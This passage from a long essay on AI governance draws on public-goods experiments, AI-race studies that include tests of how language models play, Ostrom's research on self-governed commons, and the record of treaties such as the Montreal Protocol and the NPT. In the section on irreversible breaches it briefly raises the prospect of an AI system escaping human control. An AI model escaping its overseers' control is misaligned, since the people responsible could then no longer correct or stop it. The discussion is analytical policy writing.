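The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. With a known threshold, groups were virtually certain to avoid disaster, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. With an uncertain threshold, cooperation collapsed. Players could also propose a group target and pledge an amount before contributing. Their proposals, pledges and contributions closely matched when they knew the threshold, but when they didn't, they pledged less than they proposed and gave less than they pledged.

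A little uncertainty does no harm, because giving one of the expensive chips pays as long as €15 divided by the width of the range exceeds the chip's net cost of €0.95. The range must therefore be narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on either side of such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it narrows the range enough to cross that line, at which point it may help a great deal.

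AI developers are probably in a worse position than these players, because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins and experts disagree about the probabilities. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Groups did better when members showed early on that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

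A developer deciding whether to train a slightly stronger model faces a similar calculation. If the danger might begin anywhere across a wide range of capability, one more step adds only a little risk and the developer gets all the commercial benefit, so each step can look reasonable, even the one that proves disastrous. The experiments differ in that chips from all players count toward the threshold, whereas one developer can cross a dangerous level of capability alone. The leading developer can't blame the others for the risk its next step adds, but it still bears only part of the harm.

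If developers agreed on a limit and treated it as the threshold, the limit would deter a company only if the others responded when that company crossed it, because crossing an agreed limit does not in itself cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg use similar reasoning to explain why countries adopt collective climate goals and then act as if they were unaware of the risk. Tests that locate real dangers more precisely would be a stronger deterrent, because the danger itself would then be a reason to stop.

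*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold, so thresholds are worth discussing even when they are uncertain.

### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, with 338 people in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a race. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 and earned more in that round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

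A winner could lose everything in a setback. The risk rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% if all of them were. Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who chose the unsafe move 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

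Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played. They found neither effect. The difference between 10% and the other settings is also hard to interpret, because they added the 10% version later and recruited a different mix of nationalities for it.

Their other findings come from looking for patterns in the data afterwards. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one, which fits the conditional cooperation seen in public goods games. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had just played safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.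 After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates instead suggest that players who were ahead took more risks. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for preventing a first unsafe move than for helping players who are behind.

Like the models of Han and colleagues, the experiment leaves out harm to others. People might be more careful if a setback also hurt their rival or bystanders, or less careful because others would share the loss.

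### Language models as players

Companies and governments may come to rely on AI systems for advice or delegate decisions to them, so it is of some practical use to know how these systems play. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the average share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56% for people. For three Gemini models it ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people varied widely. If many companies took advice from the same model, their choices might become more alike.

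These percentages are weak evidence of how cautious a model would be in a real race. The researchers checked in detail whether one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The results also depended on how the instructions described the company's executive. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano was more often unsafe when last (33%) than when leading (20%). This reversed when the executive was described as willing to take large risks (50% when last, 63% when leading).

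*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a wider set of 1,535 one-off decisions based on six games. In one decision, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. The models did not choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39% of cases. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

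Surprisingly, several models cooperated less in stag hunts, where mutual cooperation is stable, than in prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 chose the best joint action in 31% of the stag hunts and 59% of the dilemmas. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved outcomes by up to 31%. However, GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, also wrote and screened the scenarios, and newer models have since replaced the tested ones. The wide spread between models therefore matters more here than any one score.

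### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the United States, China and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games between 2020 and 2024, usually with 8 to 12 participants. On each turn, teams choose policies and allocate their research effort, and they can keep some actions secret. A dice roll determines whether the most advanced system is safe, and safety research affects the odds.

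Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually defected. Late negotiations under time pressure mostly failed. Companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced system the chance to delay deployment, but no team ever delayed because of safety concerns. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

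Many participants worked in AI or were training to do so, which makes their failure to cooperate more striking. But the three facilitators designed the game, decided how players' actions turned out and wrote the study. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the games. When there was a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or defect, which may have suggested cheating to the players. The players also knew that the game would end that day and that nobody would really be hurt. The exercise is therefore more useful for identifying how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often agreements would fail.

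### From students to companies and states

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is their small stakes, though that may not be the worst. *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2008) found no significant change in cooperation or punishment when the stakes of a public goods game were raised. But nobody can run the experiment with billions of dollars or national survival at stake, and a prize that makes its winner permanently dominant differs in kind from a larger sum of money.

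An important limit of these experiments is that most study individuals, while organisations make the decisions about AI. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) combined 130 comparisons between groups and individuals and found that groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were. Members of a group can justify selfishness as loyalty, and they expect the other group to be selfish too. A chief executive who would personally cooperate also answers to investors. The generosity and anger that sustain cooperation among students may therefore be weaker between companies. The effects of distrust and uncertain thresholds should carry over better, because they arise even among purely selfish players. The number of players is less of a problem, since there are about as many frontier developers as members of a typical laboratory group.

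The experiments also have a central authority: the experimenter, who reports every contribution accurately, collects every fine and prevents anyone from leaving with the money. Players decide whether to punish, but they don't have to detect violations or enforce the punishment, both of which AI developers would have to do themselves.

In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner tested punishment in games where a player who had contributed sometimes appeared not to have done so. Ordinary punishment left these groups worse off than no punishment, even in long games, and much harsher punishment left them about as well off as no punishment. AI developers would therefore gain little from penalties unless inspections rarely accused the innocent.

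## Field studies of communities that govern shared resources

In a laboratory, the experimenter keeps the accounts and collects the fines, but farmers who share a canal have to do this themselves or choose someone to do it. Some such groups have maintained their rules for centuries, so they offer evidence about self-government over far longer periods than any experiment covers.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

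The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought such groups were bound to fail. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he described a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders use it, and each extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 2 units of damage to the grazing, shared equally among all ten. A herder who adds a cow gains 1 and loses only 0.2, but if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2. Hardin concluded that people who share a resource will ruin it unless they divide it into private property or the state controls its use.

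In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) replied that some groups escape this trap and others don't, and that a good theory should explain the difference. Hardin's herders never agree on rules or keep anyone out, but many real commons belong to a village that does both. Hardin later accepted part of this criticism and wrote that he should have called his pasture an "unmanaged" commons. Ostrom writes in *Reformulating the Commons* that many communities have done very well over long periods, while others have failed to stop the overuse of their forests and fisheries.

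She also warned that Hardin's remedies could do harm. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests, including some that villages had managed for generations. Some of these governments hired too few foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid them so little that many took bribes. Villagers could no longer keep people out and the state didn't, so the forests became open to anyone. Private ownership also raises practical questions, such as who measures each share and who pays to keep everyone else out.

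### The canals of Valencia

One of Ostrom's best-documented cases is the farmland around Valencia in eastern Spain, where seven communities of farmers manage canals fed by the River Turia. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which dated from before 1238.

When water is low, as it usually is, farmers along a canal take turns in a fixed order. Each opens his gate when the water arrives and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the farmers whose crops are in most danger go first, and officials increasingly decide how long each may keep his gate open.

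This system makes cheating easy to see. The farmer next in line stands near his own gate, where he can watch the man ahead of him. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canal. They elect an official called the syndic, who must farm land on the same canal, to supervise the ditch-riders. He can lose his post if he treats people unfairly.

Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics sit as judges, except the one whose canal is involved. They question the farmers without lawyers and decide at once under that canal's rules, while other farmers watch.

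Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the charges and farmers the rest. Most fines were a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones, and officials probably considered what the offender could pay. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3%.

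Ostrom thinks heavy fines would have caused resentment among farmers who normally kept the rules and stole only when they were desperate. She reports similar leniency in Japan, where a patrolman found thirty villagers, including heads of leading households, cutting poles in a closed commons. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. The village made them donate to its school. Light penalties like these leave room for honest disagreement about a rule, and AI developers would need that room too.

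The compliance figures come from two years in the fifteenth century, so they can't show how well the system worked in other periods. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compares Ostrom's account with research published since the 1980s and argues that the account needs updating.

### Eight principles, and a test of them

Ostrom compared commons that had lasted with commons that had failed, and proposed eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tests these principles against 77 cases from 91 studies. It splits three of the principles in two. A case supports a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed. The last column shows how many cases support each principle for every case that contradicts it.

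| Principle | Content | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | It is clear who may use the resource | 5.3 |
| 1b | It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 2.2 |
| 2a | The rules suit local conditions | 5.0 |
| 2b | What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 10.0 |
| 3 | Most users can take part in changing the rules | 2.8 |
| 4a | Monitors check the users and the resource | 3.8 |
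| 4b | The monitors are users or answer to them | 11.7 |
| 5 | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances | 2.3 |
| 6 | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 3.2 |
| 7 | Outside governments don't challenge the users' right to make rules | 2.2 |
| 8 | Small groups work within larger ones, in several layers | 2.0 |

Successful and failed communities differed most in whether they had accountable monitors. Among communities with information on this point, 27 of 29 successes had them, compared with one of nine failures. The two groups differed least in whether they had layers of organisation, which were present in 27 of 31 successes and 13 of 20 failures. Such layers may help a community succeed but not be enough on their own.

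The choice of cases limits what anyone can conclude from these results. Ostrom says that her cases are in no sense a random sample. Her chapter on lasting successes, *Analyzing Long-enduring, Self-organized, and Self-governed CPRs* (2015 in the online edition), covers only institutions at least 100 years old. Cox and colleagues included many failures, but only those that researchers had chosen to study and write about. Groups that never managed to organise leave much less to study. Many cases also lacked information, and the high score for matching benefits to contributions rests on just 22 cases.

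Researchers who knew Ostrom's list might also have looked harder for its principles in communities that did well. The review provides some evidence against this bias, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly as the 60 that did. Cause and effect are harder to separate. In one study of 95 forests in India, the forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villages hired guards after the damage had begun.

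### One centre or many

Ostrom's layers are one form of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies overlap and adjust to one another, and none is in overall charge. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren developed the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many local governments provide services side by side. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* applies the term to AI because governments, companies, standards bodies and international organisations all shape the rules and none has final authority.

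Elinor Ostrom extended the idea to climate change in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). She argued that cities, regions and firms should not wait for a global treaty, because many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower energy bills. Early efforts also show others what works and help build trust. She still thought global action was necessary, and she warned of "leakage", in which polluting activity moves to places with weaker rules.

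This argument is weaker for AI. Each tonne of emissions a city avoids helps a little whatever other cities do, but caution at nine developers may achieve little if the tenth is reckless. A developer also gets fewer local benefits from precautions against a catastrophe than a city gets from cutting emissions.

Another, more general reason to prefer many centres is local knowledge. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey spent ten years testing maps of fishing sites until they found an arrangement in which no boat blocked the fish from reaching the others. Ostrom points out that officials could have drawn up such rules only by sending staff to fish there full time. Similarly, the engineers who train an AI model know things about it that a distant regulator doesn't, though they may have commercial reasons to keep that knowledge secret.

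Several centres can also try different rules at once and compare the results. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, warn that policymakers may panic about a new AI capability and regulate it in a way that makes the long-term danger worse. If a single authority makes this mistake, it affects everyone. Companies would also have to win over several regulators instead of one to get rules written in their favour. Critics in 2026 accused some AI companies of seeking such rules.

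Having many centres also spreads power. LaForge and colleagues think the greatest risks from AI could come from leaving its development to a few organisations, because too few others could correct their mistakes. They propose an observatory for AI risks that could be a network of regional offices, but they also want institutions with authority across national borders.

When several bodies share oversight, however, each may leave the same danger to the others, or each may ask a company the same questions. Developers may move to the country with the loosest rules. The bodies also need time to agree, and in an emergency it may be unclear which of them has to act. A single authority would be slow to set up, but it could then give orders without consulting other bodies.

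Several regulators can be safer or less safe than one, depending on whether a developer needs approval from all of them or from any one. Suppose five regulators each have a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer needs all five approvals, the model gets through about 0.2% of the time. If it can apply to all five and needs only one approval, the model gets through 83% of the time. A single world regulator with the same error rate would approve it 30% of the time. If the five regulators relied on the same tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the 0.2% and 83% figures would both be closer to 30%.

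A company that sells a model worldwide has to satisfy many governments or give up some markets, but one that trains a model and uses it only internally answers mainly to the country where it works. Having many centres of authority therefore offers less protection against dangers that arise before release.

### How frontier AI measures up

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, which her chapter *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* defines as resources that are hard to exclude people from and from which each user takes something that others can't then have. A published safety method is a public good instead. The closest equivalent in AI to a common-pool resource such as a fishery may be the lead that safety research has over the most capable models. A developer that advances capabilities reduces this lead for everyone, and new safety research restores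 it.

Frontier developers clearly meet only one of the principles, the one that requires a well-defined group of users (1a). Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and those companies are well known. The boundaries of the resource (1b) are much less clear, because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger starts.

They partly meet several others. Each company writes its own safety framework, so the rules suit its circumstances (2a), but the technology can make them outdated within months. The farmers of Valencia dealt with changing conditions by agreeing in advance on different rules for plentiful water, low water and drought. A safety framework can similarly specify what a company will do if tests reveal a certain danger, but the company usually judges for itself whether that condition has been met.

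Developers can help write the voluntary rules they follow (3), though the people who would suffer from a disaster have little say. Governments encourage such commitments (7), but competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. Company frameworks, national institutes and an international network form layers of a sort (8), but the network has no power to take over when a company or a government fails to deal with a problem.

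Monitoring is also half met. Outside evaluators do test models (4a), but they usually depend on the company for access. The accountability of monitors (4b), the principle with the best support in the review, is weaker. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who answers mainly to that company, whereas a ditch-rider in Valencia answered to all the farmers on the canal. Embedded evaluators would see more, but they would satisfy 4b only if other developers or the public could hold them to account.

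The remaining three principles are largely missing. Careful companies bear the costs of precautions that benefit careless ones (2b). The accord sets no penalties (5), and the European Union can punish breaches of its own law, but only by some developers. Developers also have nothing like the Thursday court (6). A company that suspects a rival of breaking a promise can complain in public or perhaps sue, but neither is likely to settle the matter quickly.

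The small number of frontier developers makes self-government easier. Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, and ten companies should find it easier to meet and to notice who is missing. Other features of the industry make it harder. Developers can't see each other's training runs the way farmers can see their neighbours' water. AI companies also may not have the ten years that Alanya's fishers had to get their rules right. Competition matters too. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India that found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were stronger.

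Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, including people who have promised nothing, and the developer can't take the copies back. This may also make those who have made promises less willing to keep them. *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* observes that even people who have limited their use of a resource for years start to care less about the future if others can destroy the resource regardless of their restraint.

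Ostrom deliberately left out cases in which resource users could seriously harm outsiders or form a cartel that controlled prices. Frontier developers might be able to do both. Farmers who agree on lax rules run short of water themselves, but lax limits on AI development also put people outside the agreement at risk. So even if developers kept their agreements as faithfully as the farmers did, the agreements might not be strict enough to protect everyone else.

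### The state in the background

Successful commons have usually had the state's consent. In 28 of the 31 successful cases for which Cox and colleagues had the information, outside governments did not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Some communities also needed the state's help. Irrigators in New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago. Ostrom argued that self-governing groups may need reliable courts to enforce the contracts they negotiate.

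Each resource she studied also lay within one country. Her cases therefore give some support to the idea that AI companies could set and police many of their own rules, if a government recognised those rules and its courts upheld them. They are less encouraging about agreements between the United States and China, because no court has that authority over both countries.

### Breaches that nobody can undo

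The communities in these studies used trial and error to find rules that worked, and Ostrom accepts that the errors may include disasters. But farmers can rebuild a dam that washes away in the first heavy rain. The irrigators of Castellón could fine a thief just a few pennies because he had only taken some of his neighbours' water, and the canal would fill again.

Many AI failures are like this. A company can correct or withdraw a model that gives bad advice. But it can't recover every copy of stolen model weights, and perhaps nobody could stop a system that escaped human control. Lenient penalties for a first offence make sense only if everyone can survive that offence. Suppose each of Castellón's 200 thefts a year had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the canals for good. The farmers would still have resisted temptation more than 99% of the time, but they would have had an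 18% chance of losing the canals each year and an 86% chance of losing them within ten years.

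## The record of treaties between states

Many of the communities in Ostrom's cases could seek recognition from a state or use its courts. States that sign a treaty have no such authority above them, so treaties are the most direct evidence of what agreements can achieve without an enforcer. There are more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

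In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic review of the effects of treaties. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

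Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas, the combined results showed no measurable effect. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. But child labour fell in countries that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

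Trade may be different because a country can withdraw a concession from one violator without affecting its other partners, whereas it can't deny clean air only to a polluter. A country also loses little when another government mistreats its own citizens, so it has little reason to punish the abuse.

The review also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI because most voluntary commitments there rely on transparency. But states choose which treaties include penalties. They may accept them only where they already mean to comply, in which case enforcement would accompany success without causing it. If they instead add penalties to the most demanding treaties,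 as Downs and colleagues' theory implies they should, the comparison understates how much enforcement helps.

Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, which is more encouraging for AI because few states have frontier developers. According to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies found the largest effects when a treaty was signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none when it came into force. He thinks that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have begun to change course.

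To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that cuts pollution by 20% with a standard error of 10 points gets a z of 2, and so does one that cuts it by 2% with a standard error of 1 point. The z-statistic therefore measures how clearly a study detected an effect, but is a poor guide to how large the effect was.

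A weak result can also reflect too little research, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. If almost every country joins a treaty, few non-members are left to compare with members. Researchers cannot count the wars that a security treaty prevented.

Treaties also differ in ways that averages don't show. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) reviews 147 articles from one journal to identify what makes environmental agreements succeed. The conditions it identifies include attention to implementation, credible and accountable leadership, and the use of other tools alongside rules.

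### States sign what they can already accept

If many treaties contain only easy promises, as Downs and colleagues warned, that could explain why states keep most of their treaties even though few have a measurable effect. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, adds that states are often unsure how much a promise will burden them, so they negotiate "shallow" treaties that essentially preserve the status quo.

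Selection also makes the record a poor guide to hard cases. Suppose states face 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. They sign treaties on 40 of the easy problems and keep 36 of those treaties. They sign treaties on five of the hard problems and keep one. States would then have kept 37 of the 45 treaties they signed, or 82%, but only one of the 50 hard problems, or 2%, would be covered by a treaty that states kept.

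Scholars disagree about how much of the apparent effect of treaties is due to selection, since states that already intend to comply are more likely to join. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that selection explained much of the effect that Beth Simmons had found. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that treaties can both screen out unwilling states and constrain the ones that join. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how strong the constraint is.

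A signed treaty may have no legal force until governments ratify it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) studied why states sign arms control agreements but don't ratify them. In a database of 128 agreements, they found no significant link between failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, procedures for disputes, or whether the agreement had two parties or many. If anything, slightly fewer signatories failed to ratify agreements with more verification.

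They think domestic politics is the more likely cause. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The database contains only agreements that negotiators finished, so their result does not show that strict inspection is easy to agree on. Inspection can stop an agreement before anyone signs it, as it did with biological weapons in 2001.

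### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in this layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the science became clearer, members agreed to phase out CFCs.

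The United States had reason to act even alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. The agency put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part. This is close to what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone.

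Industry could also adapt. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty. A ban on selling unsafe AI systems might similarly push developers toward safer methods, but nobody knows whether a safe substitute for the most capable systems is possible.

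Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade. UNEP's *Article 4* required members, from 1 January 1990, to ban imports of the main controlled substances from non-members. An earlier text with the same title provided for a ban on products that contained them, so a country that made refrigerators with CFCs risked losing its export markets. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that has since paid out more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to the fund.

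Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors to check their factories. But CFCs escape into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Detection took about six years, which was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly.

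In the 1990s the parties responded to an open breach with pressure and help. Russia missed its 1996 deadline to stop producing the banned substances. Other members restricted its exports of them, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000.

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Wang's *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026), citing the World Meteorological Organization, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992. The hole was also much smaller than its 1990–2010 average for the second year in a row.

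However, an exemption in the protocol has let more of the banned substances escape than negotiators expected. They allowed factories to keep using the substances as ingredients for other chemicals because they expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the material to escape. According to Down To Earth, the use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. This could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI agreement that exempted some uses because they looked minor, such as models a company runs only internally, could develop the same kind of gap much faster.

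### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries have much more to gain from a nuclear weapon than from cheap refrigerants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament.

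The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Inspectors measure the material at declared sites and compare the amounts with the records. They aim to detect if enough for one bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms. For material that could go straight into a weapon, they aim to do so within about a month, a deadline based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb.

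Inspectors can miss nuclear activity at sites a state hasn't declared. Through the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. They discovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can refuse to sign it.

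In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match what its government had declared, but the response didn't stop it from building a bomb. The treaty lets a member leave if it names extraordinary events that threaten its interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but this hasn't made North Korea disarm.

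India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. This is a clear example of selection, because the countries that most wanted these weapons refused to promise not to build them.

Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 US President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection. In the 1970s South Korea gave up plans for a plant to extract plutonium after the United States threatened to withdraw support, and Taiwan closed its weapons programme in 1988 under similar pressure. The United States and others learned from inspections when to apply pressure, and the inspections reassured neighbours who might otherwise have started programmes of their own.

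Such guarantees are only as reliable as the states that give them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Enforcement has also depended on the great powers. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in.

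Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, strong states have mostly restrained weaker ones. The treaty has never made a recognised nuclear power give up its weapons, whereas an agreement to limit frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons for every member. It was easy to agree on, partly because the United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, when it judged that they had little military value and others could copy them cheaply.

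The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The treaty also permits work for protective or peaceful purposes, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the ban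 came into force.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defence programme. Critics thought imperfect checks were better than none. The draft was never tried, so we don't know who was right. AI companies can raise the same objection about trade secrets.

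The lack of machinery still causes difficulty. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA without negotiating a new treaty, just by clarifying that existing duties under the convention and a Security Council resolution cover screening. But it predicts that even this would be hard to agree on in the present political climate. Screening is a weakest-link problem, because dangerous customers can order from one careless supplier even if all the others screen.

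The ban may have done some good even without inspections, since hardly any government openly defends biological weapons. But several have falsely denied having programmes, so public support for the ban is weak evidence of compliance.

### Binding targets and voluntary pledges on climate

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industralised countries binding targets that together would cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China and other developing countries had no targets. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target by a wide margin. A country that missed its target would get a tougher target in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving.

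The countries that stayed met their targets as a group, but much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc. Worldwide emissions kept rising. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the protocol did worse than trade and finance treaties in Hoffman and colleagues' review.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Countries must report their progress and update their targets, but face no penalty for missing them. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the current targets, if countries meet them, would limit warming to 2.3–2.5°C, above the agreement's goal of well below 2°C.

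Binding targets drove away countries that would have had to change a great deal. Most countries stayed in under the voluntary pledges of the Paris Agreement, which let each one do as little as it chose. AI companies' safety frameworks follow the same model, since each company writes its own.

### The cases compared

| Case | Actors who matter most | Can others see a breach? | Gain from cheating | Substitutes | How fast harm can follow |
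|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers | Yes, in the air, though tracing it takes years | Modest profits | Available within years | Over decades |
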